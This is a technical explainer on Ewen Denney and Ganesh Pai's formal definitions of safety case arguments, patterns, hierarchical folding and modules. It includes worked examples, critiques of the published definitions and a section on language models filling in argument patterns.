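# Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai's formal foundations for safety case patterns, hierarchical arguments and modules

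## What is a safety argument, and which part of it did Denney and Pai make formal?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write it to help regulators, independent auditors and the managers who accept the remaining risk decide whether the system may operate. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need one to gain approval, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases*. Offshore oil and gas companies, carmakers and civil aviation organisations use them too, according to NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020).

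The other common route to approval is to follow a standard that prescribes processes and documents. Denney and Pai (2012), in *A Lightweight Methodology for Safety Case Assembly*, objected that this leaves largely unstated why producing those documents should mean the system is safe. A safety case states the reasoning explicitly, so a reviewer can disagree with it.

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages. In *Formal Foundations for Hierarchical Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Whiteside (2015) cite a preliminary safety case for surveillance on airport surfaces, which the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL issued in 2011. It is about 200 pages long, and they expected it to grow as the interim and operational versions followed. In *Hierarchical Safety Cases*, Denney and Whiteside (2012) give a length of 490 to 660 pages for the safety case of a typical medium-sized North Sea production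 platform. Much of a safety case is background, such as hazard analysis, and engineers usually spell out an argument only for the key parts. Even so, Denney and Pai report in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* that one slice through the argument for an unmanned aircraft had more than 500 elements.

Deep inside an argument of that size, a reviewer can struggle to tell how a claim about a single software function relates to the safety of the whole aircraft. The engineers who maintain the argument build most of it by hand, often by copying and pasting, and when a component changes they have to find every part of the argument that depended on it. Denney and Pai wanted software to take over some of this work, which required an exact definition of the diagrams.

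Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai did the work at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, for the contractor SGT. Iain Whiteside joined them as an intern from the University of Edinburgh. The *Lightweight Methodology* paper appeared in September 2012, and Denney and Whiteside's report *Hierarchical Safety Cases*, on folding an argument into levels, followed that December. Denney, Pai and Whiteside published a short conference paper with the same title and subject in May 2013. Denney and Pai's *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns*, on reusable arguments, came out the same year. *Formal Foundations* appeared in January 2015, Denney and Pai's long report *Safety Case Patterns* in February, and their *Towards a Formal Basis for Modular Safety Cases*, on arguments kept in separate parts, in September. The undated *Tool Support* manuscript collects the definitions and describes AdvoCATE, the program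 that implements them.

### The battery example

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram of linked nodes. In the *Tool Support* manuscript, Denney and Pai introduce it with a nine-node diagram of an argument about a lithium-polymer battery system.

| Node | Kind | Content | Links to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | goal | The system acceptably tolerates battery failures | C1, S1, S2 |
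| C1 | context | Failure modes and effects analysis of the battery system | none |
| S1 | strategy | Argue over the identified failure modes | J1, G2, G3 |
| J1 | justification | The failure modes characterise the set of battery failures | none |
| S2 | strategy, undeveloped | Argue from redundancy | A1 |
| A1 | assumption | The spare battery system fails independently of the primary one | none |
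| G2 | goal | The design eliminates short circuits | E1 |
| G3 | goal, undeveloped | The design acceptably mitigates thermal runaway | none |
| E1 | evidence | Short circuit analysis | none |

A goal is a claim. The top goal, G1, has a context node that specifies what the claim is about, here by pointing to a failure modes and effects analysis, a systematic list of the ways the parts can fail and what happens when they do. A strategy is the way an author breaks down or supports a claim, and G1 has two. S1 splits G1 by identified failure mode, giving one claim about short circuits and another about thermal runaway, the self-feeding overheating that can set such batteries on fire. J1 is the reason for arguing this way.

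S2 relies on the spare battery and on the assumption in A1. That assumption matters because the second battery would add little safety if one overheated compartment could disable both.

In GSN, a diamond marks an unfinished node, and two nodes in this diagram have one. The claim about thermal runaway has no support yet, and the redundancy strategy has no argument below it. Only the short-circuit branch reaches evidence, in a node that GSN calls a "solution". That node briefly describes the analysis and points to the separate document that contains it.

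The diagram has two kinds of arrow. "Is Supported By" arrows join goals, strategies and evidence, and "In Context Of" arrows attach the contexts, assumptions and justifications.

### The definition of an argument structure

Denney and Pai define an argument structure, apart from how it is drawn, as a triple ⟨N, l, →⟩. N is a set of nodes, and l is a family of labelling functions that give each node a type, a description, a set of metadata and a status, which is either empty or "to be developed". The arrow is a relation on nodes, where n → m means that a link runs from n to m. For the battery, N has nine members and the relation holds between eight pairs.

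The links must form a finite forest, meaning one or more separate trees. This rules out loops, and it also means that no node has more than one link coming in. A finished argument has a single root, but the definition allows several so that it also covers fragments still under construction. Five further conditions apply. With s, g, e, a, j and c for strategy, goal, evidence, assumption, justification and context, they are:

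1. Every root is a goal: if n is a root, then type(n) = g.
2. Links leave only goals and strategies: if n → m, then type(n) ∈ {s, g}.
3. A goal does not link directly to a goal: if n → m and type(n) = g, then type(m) ∈ {s, e, a, j, c}.
4. A strategy does not link directly to a strategy or to evidence: if n → m and type(n) = s, then type(m) ∈ {g, a, j, c}.
5. Only goals and strategies can be undeveloped: if "to be developed" is in status(n), then type(n) ∈ {g, s}.

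The third condition requires a strategy between a claim and the smaller claims that support it, so authors must state why the smaller claims support the larger one. The fourth ensures that every piece of evidence is attached to a claim about what that evidence establishes. Denney and Pai call such a claim an evidence assertion; in the battery example it is G2. The definition has no separate symbols for the two kinds of arrow, because an arrow's kind is determined by the type of the node it points to.

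The battery diagram meets the conditions. Its only root is G1, a goal. All eight links start from goals or strategies: G1 links to two strategies and a context, S1 to a justification and two goals, S2 to an assumption, and G2 to evidence. The undeveloped nodes are a strategy and a goal, and every node except G1 has exactly one incoming link. Removing S1 and linking G1 directly to G2 and G3 would break the third condition, although Denney and Pai concede that people who draw GSN diagrams often link goals directly to goals. GSN itself has few such restrictions.

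So the diagram is well-formed but unfinished. Denney and colleagues call an argument with a single root fully developed if every goal has a path to some evidence node. The battery argument is not fully developed, because G3 has no such path. They add that this definition amounts to requiring every path through the goals and strategies to lead to evidence, but the example shows that the two conditions differ slightly. If someone attached a test report to G3 that settled the question of thermal runaway, every goal would reach evidence, including G1 by way of S1, but the path from G1 to S2 would still stop at a strategy with nothing beneath it. They seem to intend the stricter condition, that every path must lead to evidence.

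### Trees, or graphs without cycles?

The forest condition switched back and forth between a looser and a stricter form. In September 2012 Denney and Pai required only that the chain from goals to subgoals contain no cycles. Three months later Denney and Whiteside required trees. They acknowledged in a footnote that GSN has no such restriction and that AdvoCATE did not enforce it; one of their own diagrams had a goal under two strategies. The 2013 patterns paper returned to the looser form, allowing any finite directed graph without cycles, so branches could meet again lower down. The 2015 hierarchy paper and the 2015 patterns report both required trees again.

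The choice of definition determines whether two claims can share evidence. Suppose the short circuit analysis also supported a second claim, say that the battery wiring meets its specification. Under the 2013 definition, both claims can link to E1. Under the tree definition, E1 can have only one incoming link, so the engineer has to draw a second evidence node that points to the same document. A reader then can't see from the links alone that an error in the analysis would undermine both claims. Sharing a subclaim is even more awkward, because the engineer would have to copy the whole branch below it.

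Others in the field take sharing for granted. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, points out that a structured argument may not be a tree because of it. Denney and colleagues know the objection and mention that several claims in security arguments commonly rest on the same evidence. They reply that in a strictly well-formed argument the evidence assertions would rarely be identical, because two higher-level claims that draw on one report usually need it to establish slightly different things. That is a fair reason for keeping the two assertions apart, but a weaker one for duplicating the evidence node beneath them, since both can still depend on one report.

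Trees suit the theory of folding, which Denney and Pai modelled on earlier work on hierarchical proof trees. The choice of convention matters less in practice than the definitions suggest, because AdvoCATE accepts both conventions for shared evidence and both for direct links between goals.

### Two meanings of "formal"

All these conditions concern the types of nodes and the links between them. The definition treats the text inside a node as just a string of characters. Denney and Pai said so from the start, writing in 2012 that they "ignore semantic concerns and use a purely structural definition".

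A safety argument can satisfy the formal conditions and still omit a serious hazard. If G3, the claim about thermal runaway, is deleted from the battery argument, the eight remaining nodes still satisfy every condition, and the diagram has one unfinished node instead of two. Its structure has improved, but the argument is worse because it omits a failure that can start a fire.

In a stronger sense of "formal", an author writes the claims themselves in a formal logic, so that a machine can check whether the conclusion follows. Rushby describes a deductively sound argument as a proof in some logical system, whose reasoning one can check without knowing what the symbols stand for. B follows from "A implies B" and "A", whatever A and B may be. To treat S1 this way, an engineer would need two premises. The first is that every battery failure falls under some identified failure mode, which is roughly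 the content of J1. The second is that short circuits and thermal runaway are the only identified modes, which no node in the diagram states. The engineer would also have to connect three different words, since the design "eliminates" short circuits and "mitigates" thermal runaway, while the top claim is that the system "tolerates" failures. If G3 were removed, the proof would fail. A proof checker still could not show whether the original failure analysis had missed something.

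Assumptions show the same difference. Rushby complains that the usual notations lack rigorous semantics. One example is how to interpret an assumption, including whether the neighbouring claims make sense if it is false. Denney and Pai's definition gives the assumption A1 a type and a place below S2, but it doesn't specify what happens to G1 if A1 is false.

Denney and Whiteside do compare safety cases to proofs, with strategies resembling rules of inference and evidence nodes resembling axioms. But they note that a goal in a safety case may have several strategies that each support it independently, for extra assurance, whereas a theorem needs only one proof. The two strategies under G1 are an example. Whether S1 alone would be enough to support G1 is an engineering question, and the links do not record the answer.

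Other researchers have proposed going further by putting the claims into logic. That remains contested, partly because it might limit who can read the result, as Graydon warns in *Formal Assurance Arguments*. Denney and Pai's arguments stay in ordinary prose, though formal proofs can support them. For example, a verification tool called AutoCert generated a section of the safety case for the Swift, an unmanned aircraft that NASA Ames was developing, from machine proofs about the flight software. Theorem provers checked those proofs, but the steps from correct software to a safe aircraft were still sentences in boxes for people to judge.

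## How can an argument pattern be given an exact meaning and filled in by a program?

Engineers reused safety arguments long before anyone formalised them. Kelly and McDermid (1998), in *Safety Case Patterns – Reusing Successful Arguments*, found that they commonly did so by cutting and pasting text from one project's safety case into the next. The pasted text may carry over an assumption that held for the old system but fails for the new one. Pasting also leaves no record of where an argument was reused, so when someone finds a fault in the original, nobody knows which later safety cases repeat it.

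Kelly and McDermid proposed patterns instead. A pattern is a GSN diagram with gaps, plus notes on its purpose and when to use it. One of their examples has the top goal "{System X} is Safe", with braces around the gap. A strategy splits that goal into one goal per safety-related function, along a link marked *n*, and a note explains that *n* is the number of functions. Someone using the pattern must also claim either that the functions do not interact or that their interactions cause no hazard.

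An engineer applies such a pattern by reading the notes, copying the diagram and editing it. Kelly and McDermid wanted guidance that people could adapt, and a note about *n* is enough for that. A program needs an exact specification of which parts may repeat, how often, and where the missing text comes from.

### What a pattern contains

Denney and Pai defined a pattern in 2013 as a tuple ⟨N, l, t, p, m, c, →⟩. The nodes N, their types l and their text t work as in an ordinary argument structure, and the same rules govern which types may link to which. The rest is new:

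- **Parameters (p).** A node may have a parameter with a name and a type, such as {c :: cause}. Denney and Pai call a node with a parameter a data node and a node with fixed text a boilerplate node.
- **Multiplicity (m).** Each link has a range l..h that limits how many copies of the node below it an argument may contain. A range of 0..1 makes the node optional.
- **Choice (c).** An arrow may run from one node to a set of alternatives, with a range for how many of them the author must take.
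- **Loops.** Links may lead back up the diagram, which the rules for finished arguments forbid.

Their main example is the requirements breakdown pattern, which spells out the argument implicit in a table of requirements. G1 claims that some requirement holds, and two context nodes give its source and the part of the system it applies to. At least one of three strategies supports G1. S1 argues over lower-level requirements and leads to G2, a claim that one of them holds. S2 does the same for allocated requirements and leads to G3. S3 appeals to a verification method and leads to G4, a claim about what the result establishes, which is supported by the evidence E1. G2 and G3 are also claims about requirements, so loops run from them back to the strategies.

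### Two ways to write a pattern that nobody can fill in

Suppose a battery pattern lets the strategy "argue by independent test" repeat one to three times, and has only the fixed claim "the test found no fault" below it. No data could determine how many copies the argument should contain, and the copies would all be identical. If the claim instead reads "test {t :: test} found no fault", a list of two tests produces two copies, one for each test.

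Denney and Pai therefore require every repeated boilerplate node to lead to a data node, with no other repeated boilerplate node in between. Without the second half of the rule, a program given two tests could build either one strategy with two claims below it or two strategies with one claim each. In 2013 they counted a node as repeated if its upper limit was above 1, and in their 2015 report if its upper limit exceeded its lower one. The later definition fits the rule's purpose better, because when both limits are two, the number is already fixed.

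Loops cause a different failure, in which a pattern has no finished instance even though every node and link obeys the type rules. If S3 were removed from the requirements breakdown pattern, an author arguing for a requirement R1 would have to use S1 or S2. Either one produces another claim about a requirement, which again needs S1 or S2, so the argument can never be finished. S3 lets any claim leave the loop through verification.

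The rule against such loops depends on whether one node "must reach" a set of others. A pattern is well-founded if there is no node *a* and set B, with *a* outside B, such that *a* must reach B and every member of B must reach *a*. If S1 were the only strategy left, S1 would have to reach G2 and G2 would have to reach S1, so the pattern would not be well-founded. The rule uses sets because a choice can offer several loops, and an author could otherwise follow one loop after another forever.

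The formula for "must reach" does not quite capture this idea. It holds if, for some number *n*, every path of *n* links from *a* passes through B. No links leave an evidence node, so no paths of one or more links start there, and the formula holds trivially. Under the formula, then, E1 must reach G4. G4 must also reach E1, so the two count as an inescapable loop, and the rule would reject the requirements breakdown pattern itself. The 2015 report reworded the formula but did not fix the problem. The accompanying examples make the intention clear, but implementing the formula as printed would produce the wrong check. Denney and Pai wrote in that report that they had not yet defined algorithms for checking either restriction.

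### From a pattern to a set of arguments

To say what a pattern means, Denney and Pai define four steps, each of which removes something the pattern leaves open:

1. **Fill a parameter.** Replace it with a value of the right type.
2. **Resolve a choice.** Keep some of the alternatives, as many as the range allows.
3. **Resolve a repetition.** Replace a repeated link with *n* links to *n* copies, where *n* is within the range.
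4. **Unfold a loop.** Replace the link that leads back with a link to a fresh copy of the looped part.

To support R1 through a lower-level requirement R1.1 and a test, an author would choose S1 below G1, fill G2 with R1.1, unfold the loop, choose S3 in the new copy, and fill in the test and its result. The order of steps can change the outcome. If the author chooses S1 below G2 before unfolding the loop, every later copy will contain only S1, and the author can never leave the loop.

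The meaning of a pattern P is then the set of all concrete arguments that these steps can produce:

P = {A | P ⊑ C and E(A) = C}

P ⊑ C means that some sequence of steps leads from P to C. E(A) is the argument A rewritten as a pattern with no parameters and every range fixed at 1..1, so that both sides of ⊑ are patterns. A pattern with a loop usually has infinitely many instances.

This determines whether an argument follows a pattern, but only by its structure. For example, if the parameter in G2 has the type "requirement", the set includes arguments that support R1 with an unrelated lower-level requirement.

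### The P-table and the program

For a program to carry out the steps, someone has to supply all the decisions in advance. Denney and Pai put them in a P-table, which has a column for each data node in the pattern. Each row describes one pass through the pattern. Because of loops, the same pattern node can appear many times in the argument, so each row after the first has a label, called the join point, that shows where it starts. The join point pairs a pattern node with a value. For example, (G2, R1.2) means that the row continues from the claim about lower-level requirement R1.2.

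The values determine everything else. If a row has lower-level requirements but no allocated ones, the program builds S1 and leaves out S2. If a cell has two values, the program makes two copies, and a further row can add another pass through the loop.

A table complies with a pattern if the number of values for each node is within that node's multiplicity range, and if any row that fills a node also fills a chain of data nodes above it, back to the join point. A row that supplied a test result without a verification method would fail, because the program would have nowhere to attach the result. The rows must also be ordered so that each join point has appeared as a value in an earlier row.

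The program takes the rows from top to bottom. For the first row it creates the root goal, and for each later row it finds the node that the join point names. It then goes through the columns from left to right. Wherever it finds a value, it copies the boilerplate between the previous data node and the new one, creates the new node with the value in place of the parameter, and connects them. It records what it has added so that it doesn't duplicate boilerplate, except below a repeated link, where each value needs its own copy.

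Denney and Pai apply this to part of a hazard table for the Swift, the unmanned aircraft from the AutoCert example. The pattern starts from a claim that the design mitigates a hazard, which a safety case author can support in three ways. The first is to argue over lower-level hazards, which leads back to the same kind of claim. The second is to argue over the hazard's causes and modes, where a mode is a form the failure takes, such as a switch stuck open. The third is to appeal to a mitigation mechanism, which leads to a claim that a safety requirement holds. The P-table has ten rows.

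| Row | Starts from | Values | What the program adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root | hazard HR1.4 | top claim, about avionics system failure |
| 2 | HR1.4 | hazard HR1.4.5 | strategy over lower-level hazards; claim about flight-critical system failure |
| 3 | HR1.4.5 | hazard HR1.4.5.3; mitigation MI1.4.5; requirement RG1.4.3 | strategy over lower-level hazards and claim about loss of Bank A; separately, redundancy strategy and claim that the dual-redundancy requirement holds |
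| 4 | HR1.4.5.3 | cause C1.4.5.3-1 | strategy over causes and modes; claim about electrical overload |
| 5 | HR1.4.5.3 | mode C1.4.5.3-2 | claim about mechanical decoupling, under the same strategy |
| 6 | C1.4.5.3-1 | mitigation MI1.4.5.3-1; requirement RG2.1.7 | wire-sizing strategy; claim that the wire-sizing requirement holds |
| 7 | C1.4.5.3-2 | mitigation MI1.4.5.3-2; requirement RG.166 | fastener-design strategy; claim that the locking requirement holds |
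| 8 | C1.4.5.3-2 | mitigation MI1.4.5.3-3; requirement PF1.5 | pre-flight-check strategy; claim that the checklist requirement holds |
| 9 | HR1.4.5 | hazard HR1.4.5.5 | claim about switch failure, under the strategy from row 3 |
| 10 | HR1.4.5.5 | mode MO1.4.5.5 | strategy over causes and modes; claim about the switch sticking open |

The result has eleven goals, eight strategies and no evidence. The switch branch stops at row 10 because this part of the hazard table has no mitigation for a switch that sticks open. The other branches end in claims that a safety requirement holds. The requirements breakdown pattern starts from this kind of claim, so a second table can extend those branches to evidence. An engineer must still write some of the goals' text. In the published example of that second stage, the goals directly above the evidence contain only the placeholder "Evidence Assertion",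 because nobody can supply their text until the rest of the branch exists.

### Is the program correct?

In their 2013 paper, Denney and Pai state "without proof" that if the pattern P obeys both restrictions and the table τ complies with P, then instantiate(P, τ) ∈ P. This means that the program's output is one of the arguments the pattern stands for. The claim is too strong, because the paper also lets a table leave parameters out, and such a table can produce an argument that stops partway.

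In the 2015 report, Denney and Pai correct the statement and call it a theorem. A compliant table now yields part of a legitimate instance, or a complete one if the table is "full", meaning that it also supplies everything the pattern requires further down. They add a third restriction on patterns, meant to ensure that no node in the output has two parents.

Denney and Pai sketch a proof of the theorem. They say that the full proof needs three nested inductions, over rows, columns and values. The sketch covers only the rows, by following one representative row through one representative pattern.

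A full proof would have had to resolve at least two problems. First, in the report's main example, one requirement can be supported by both S1 and S2, and the claims below each can lead to S3. The new restriction seems to forbid exactly this, so the theorem would not cover the example. Second, the algorithm clears its record of added boilerplate at the start of every row. Followed literally, it would give mechanical decoupling a separate strategy in row 5, whereas the published Swift diagram puts both claims under one strategy. Denney and Pai's software evidently handles both cases, so the fault is probably in the written account.

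### Two slips in the Swift table

The Swift example also contains two apparent mistakes that no proof about the algorithm would have revealed. Electrical overload (C1.4.5.3-1) appears in the argument as a hazard cause, and the sticking switch (MO1.4.5.5) as a hazard mode. Mechanical decoupling (C1.4.5.3-2) also appears as a mode, although its identifier starts with C, so either its identifier or its column is presumably wrong.

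The other mistake is in the identifier of the requirement that all fasteners have locking mechanisms. It is RF.166 in the hazard table but was entered as RG.166 in the P-table, and the program copied the error into the argument. An engineer who looked up RG.166 to find the matching verification results would find nothing, or the results for some other requirement.

The definition of a P-table requires each value to have the right type. But in the version of the pattern that Denney and Pai used here, every parameter has the type "string", so any text meets this requirement. The P-table has headings such as "Hazard Cause" and "Hazard Mode", but the 2013 paper describes such labels as clarification for the reader, outside the formal data model.

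Stricter types could have exposed both errors. The 2015 report gives the same pattern separate types for causes, modes and requirements, and in the formal definition no value can belong to two types. If the project had registered C1.4.5.3-2 as a cause, putting it in the mode column would have violated the definition, and a type check could have caught it. Catching RG.166 would have required a type that lists the project's actual requirements, because a type that accepted anything resembling a requirement number would have accepted it.

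### Filling in patterns with a language model

Someone still has to build the P-table, usually from information scattered across engineering documents. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) tried to do without the table. Inspired by the 2013 definition, they rewrote patterns as lists of statements such as "SupportedBy (G1, S1, 3)" and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Their notation marks gaps, choices and repetitions, but it has no types for the gaps and no loops.

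Odu and colleagues took published patterns for five systems, each with an argument that people had already derived from it. They used one as a worked example for the models and the other four as tests. In eight experiments, they gave the models the pattern with different combinations of the worked example, an explanation of GSN, and information about the system. They ran each experiment five times, and the models produced 320 arguments in total. They scored these against the human-made versions for character-by-character similarity, overlap in wording (BLEU) and similarity of meaning, on scales where 1 is a perfect match.

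With no pattern or other help, the models' median character scores never exceeded 0.05. With a pattern, GPT-4o reached 0.74 to 0.85 on a collision-avoidance system for drones, but only 0.22 to 0.35 on an infusion pump and 0.10 to 0.28 on instant-messaging software. Scores for meaning depended heavily on information about the system. On the infusion pump, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.81 to 0.37 when only that information was missing. Two of the researchers rated forty of the arguments from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable), and their averages for each system and model ranged from 2 to 3.8. The researchers concluded that a person should stay involved. Both models have long been superseded, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

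The result most relevant to the theory of patterns is for an underwater vehicle, where the human-made argument had 24 elements, GPT-4o's had 42 and GPT-4 Turbo's had 18. Odu and colleagues attribute this partly to ranges such as "one or more", which the models interpreted differently. In Denney and Pai's scheme, a range only sets limits and the table supplies the number, but here the models had to work out the number themselves. The scoring has a related weakness because one copy and three copies both satisfy "one or more", so an argument can follow its pattern perfectly and still lose marks for differing from a particular engineer's version.

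The group then built this method into a web tool, described in *SmartGSN* (Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues, 2024). The user supplies a pattern and information about the system, a model drafts the argument, and the user repairs it by hand. The group's evaluation tested a different feature, the detection of patterns in existing arguments.

Replacing the algorithm with a model gives up a guarantee about structure. If the theorem holds, an argument built from a compliant table has a form that the pattern allows, whereas a model's argument has to be checked. Odu and colleagues found duplicated goals and leftover pattern symbols in some outputs. A program that tested whether an argument is an instance of a pattern would catch such faults in any argument, and in 2015 Denney and Pai listed that check among those they had still to define. It would not restore the trail from each value in the argument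 back to a cell in a table, which lets a reader find where RF.166 turned into RG.166.

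## How can a large argument be folded or divided without losing its structure?

A program that fills in patterns can produce an argument too large to take in at once. Denney and Pai report that colleagues at NASA Ames used their program to build a structure of well over two thousand nodes, covering more than five hundred requirements for a model of a twin-engine transport aircraft. Readers can manage a diagram that large by hiding parts of it, and teams can split it into parts that different people maintain. Denney and his co-authors developed a theory of hierarchy for hiding parts and a separate theory of modules for splitting the argument.

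### Boxes around parts of an argument

Denney and Pai's use of hierarchy came from earlier work on machine proofs. In 2006 Denney, John Power and Konstantinos Tourlas defined hierarchical proof trees, or hiproofs. Proof software often carries out many small inference steps under one command. A hiproof puts a box around these steps, so a reader can treat the box as a single step or open it and check each step inside.

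Denney and Whiteside carried the idea over to GSN. They call the box a hierarchical node, or hinode, and an argument that may contain such boxes a hierarchical safety case, or hicase. Hiproofs have no counterpart to GSN's different node types, whereas a closed hinode has to stand in for a particular kind of GSN node. There are three kinds:

- **A hierarchical goal** starts at a goal and hides some or all of the argument beneath it. Any node directly below the box is a strategy or evidence.
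- **A hierarchical strategy** starts at a strategy. It has goals directly below it, or its contents are unfinished.
- **Hierarchical evidence** starts at a strategy or an evidence node. It has nothing below it, and its contents are fully developed.

A hierarchical strategy can merge a chain of strategies into one, and it can also hide side branches. In the argument for the Swift's autopilot, Denney and Whiteside used one to hide two finished branches about whether the software had been initialised and the waypoints defined, which the developer considered unimportant. The only claim still visible below the closed strategy was that the specification for computing the aircraft's angle of attack was correct.

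### The "is inside" relation

A hicase is a tuple ⟨N, l, →, ≤⟩. The nodes, labels and links work as before, and n < n′ means that node n is inside node n′. This second relation also forms a forest, so two boxes can be nested or separate but can't partly overlap. Denney and colleagues add conditions on how boxes and links interact:

1. A link that comes from outside a box stops at the box: if v → w₁ and w₁ < w₂, then v < w₂.
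2. A link that leaves a box starts at a node inside it, never at the box itself.
3. No chain of links leads from a node to a box that encloses it.
4. Each box has a single starting node. Of the nodes immediately inside it, at most one has no incoming link, and the same holds at the top level.

Denney and Pai also put contexts, assumptions and justifications inside the box with the nodes they belong to, because attaching them to the outside would have cluttered the diagram.

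The contents of a hinode (hierarchical node) are supposed to determine its kind. Denney and colleagues state as a theorem that no hinode can meet the criteria for more than one kind, but omit the proof for lack of space. The theorem is false under the criteria as printed. A hinode that starts at a strategy counts as a hierarchical strategy if every node directly below it is a goal. A hinode with nothing below it meets this criterion trivially, so one that contains a finished argument starting at a strategy is both a hierarchical strategy and hierarchical evidence. Requiring at least one goal below a hierarchical strategy, unless its contents are unfinished, would fix this, and their explanation already implies that requirement.

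### Taking the boxes away

To ensure that folding doesn't change the argument, Denney and colleagues define the skeleton of a hicase, the flat argument left when every hinode is removed. The skeleton keeps all the ordinary nodes and the links between them. A link that used to end at a hinode now runs to that hinode's starting node.

The 2012 definition was wrong about this last step. It extended the link to every ordinary node in the box, so removing a box that supported a claim would have linked the claim directly to all the smaller claims inside. Denney and Whiteside missed the error in their proof sketch, which relied on the corresponding result for hiproofs. The 2015 definition mentions only the starting node.

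The 2015 paper gives two theorems about skeletons. The first, stated without proof, is that the skeleton of any hicase is a well-formed argument. The second, with a sketched proof, is that adding a hinode leaves the skeleton unchanged. Adding a hinode redirects the link that entered the fragment so that it stops at the hinode, and removing the hinode restores the link. Two engineers could therefore fold the same argument quite differently and still recover the same diagram by removing all the hinodes.

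### Choosing which boxes to open

A reader usually wants some boxes open and others closed. Denney and Whiteside's software already allowed this in 2012, but they left the theory for later. The 2015 paper defines a view as a slice through the hierarchy that shows, for each box, either the box or its contents. It includes proofs that the skeleton is a view and that every view is a well-formed argument.

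The definition needs two corrections before those results hold. It sets two rules for N′, the set of visible nodes. No visible node may be inside another, and if v₁ is visible and neither v₁ nor v₂ is inside the other, then v₂ must be visible too. The second rule is meant to prevent gaps in a view.

If a goal G is linked to a box H containing a single evidence node E, there are two sensible views: {G, E} with the box open and {G, H} with it closed. In {G, E}, which is also the skeleton, G is visible and neither G nor H is inside the other, so H must be visible too. But E is inside H, and the two can't appear together. {G, H} fails in the same way, because G forces E to appear alongside H. Only the empty set satisfies both rules. The printed proof that the skeleton is a view fails here because it compares the links but omits the rule about gaps.

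The rule works if it applies only to a node unrelated to *every* displayed node. The set {G, E} then does not have to include H, because H encloses E. The set {G} still fails, as it should, because H and E are both unrelated to G.

The other fault is that the definition covers links that leave a closed box and links that enter an open box, but not links that do both. Suppose G is inside a box K, and a reader closes K and opens H. The view shows K and E with no link between them, so E is a root that isn't a goal, which breaks the rules for a well-formed argument. Adding a case that links a closed box to the starting node of an open one fixes this.

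AdvoCATE's display differs slightly from the theory. When a user opens a hinode, the software shows its contents still inside the outline of the box.

### From 45 nodes to 6

Denney and colleagues apply these methods to a fragment of a real safety case. Unmanned aircraft were to fly through a corridor of airspace while ground radar scanned for other aircraft. The fragment's top claim, G7, is that the system acceptably avoids intruders in the corridor. A strategy splits this claim into G8, about procedures, and G9, about equipment. The fragment has 45 nodes: 15 goals, 9 strategies, 7 evidence nodes, 9 contexts, 3 justifications and 2 assumptions.

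The longer account by Denney and Pai folds it with eight hinodes.

| Hinode | Kind | What it encloses | Directly below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HS1 | strategy | chain of strategies about procedures for the aircraft's operators | G11, G15 |
| HE2 | evidence | argument for G15, from rules for entering and leaving the corridor | nothing |
| HS2 | strategy | chain of strategies about coordination with air traffic control | G18, G19 |
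| HS3 | strategy | argument for G18, from sharing information about flights | nothing |
| HG2 | goal | G8 and everything beneath it, including the four hinodes above | nothing |
| HE1 | evidence | argument from the altitude-reporting transponder on board | nothing |
| HS4 | strategy | undeveloped argument from airworthiness | nothing |
| HG1 | goal | G9 and everything beneath it, including HE1 and HS4 | nothing |

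To make HS1, the user selects G8, where the box begins, and G11 and G15, where it stops. AdvoCATE works out the rest from the rules. If the user selects no stopping points, the box extends all the way down.

HE2 and HS3 look alike from outside, since each supports one claim and has nothing below it. HE2 is hierarchical evidence, but HS3 is a hierarchical strategy because S10, the strategy it begins with, has the diamond that marks an unfinished node. S10 argues from communication and coordination, and the three claims beneath it have evidence: notices to pilots, radio calls on a shared frequency and recorded broadcasts at nearby airports. Without the diamond, HS3 would also be hierarchical evidence. Classification in the software evidently depends on the diamond here, whereas the printed criterion depends only on whether there is evidence.

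Closing HG1 and HG2 leaves six nodes: G7, the strategy that splits it, two contexts and the two closed boxes. A hinode counts as undeveloped if anything inside it is undeveloped, so a closed box still shows that work remains. This improved on the 2012 rule, which passed the undeveloped mark only between nodes of the same type, so a closed goal could have looked finished even with an unfinished strategy inside.

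The closed boxes conceal both assumptions, that the aircraft is airworthy and that the radar reliably detects and tracks intruders. The second is crucial, because a procedure for avoiding an aircraft helps little if nobody has detected it. Denney and Whiteside admitted in 2012 that they had not carefully considered assumptions and contexts. A simple remedy would be to mark closed boxes that contain assumptions, with a mark like the one for unfinished work.

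### Splitting an argument into modules

Folding leaves a single diagram that everyone shares. Modules came from a different problem, that of certifying integrated modular avionics, which Kelly (2001) took as the starting point in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*. These are aircraft electronics whose functions engineers can allocate flexibly and reconfigure during the aircraft's life. Traditional certification defines a system as one fixed whole and gives it a custom safety case, which fits badly with a system designed to be rearranged. If the argument is divided into modules, a change to one function need not reopen all of it.

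GSN connects such parts with public nodes and away nodes. A public node is a goal, context or evidence node that other modules may use. An away node repeats the content of a public node from another module and gives that module's name. An away goal can support a strategy, as any subgoal can, or be attached as context, where it works like a justification backed by a full argument in another module.

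Denney and Pai formalise the division of an argument into modules by extending the argument structure. A node's status can now include "public" or "away", and a function maps each away node to a module and a public node within it. One new node type refers to a whole module, and another refers to a contract.

A contract describes how modules fit together. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, describes using a contract to show how the claims of one module support the arguments of another. Contracts were originally tables, but Denney and Pai follow a later proposal to draw them in GSN, as small arguments in their own modules. A goal can then refer to a contract before anyone has specified the module that will support the goal. If the contract doesn't exist yet either, the goal has a mark meaning "to be supported by contract".

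Modules form a containment forest, in which a module can contain other modules, arguments and contracts. Arguments and contracts cannot contain any of these, and every root is a module. The forest can have several roots, and a module can be empty, because the definition has to cover projects that are still under way.

### Which modules can refer to which

References between modules must satisfy two sets of rules. A collection of modules is well-formed if each reference has the right type and data, so that an away goal, for example, points to a goal. It is well-scoped if every target exists and is in a permitted place, and if no chain of references leads back to its start. Without the ban on cycles, two modules could each rest on the other while every local diagram looked properly supported.

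The detect-and-avoid safety case shows what "a permitted place" means. Its modules are arranged as follows:

- a top-level module
- AvdReq, on the requirements for avoiding aircraft
- DetReq, on the requirements for detecting them
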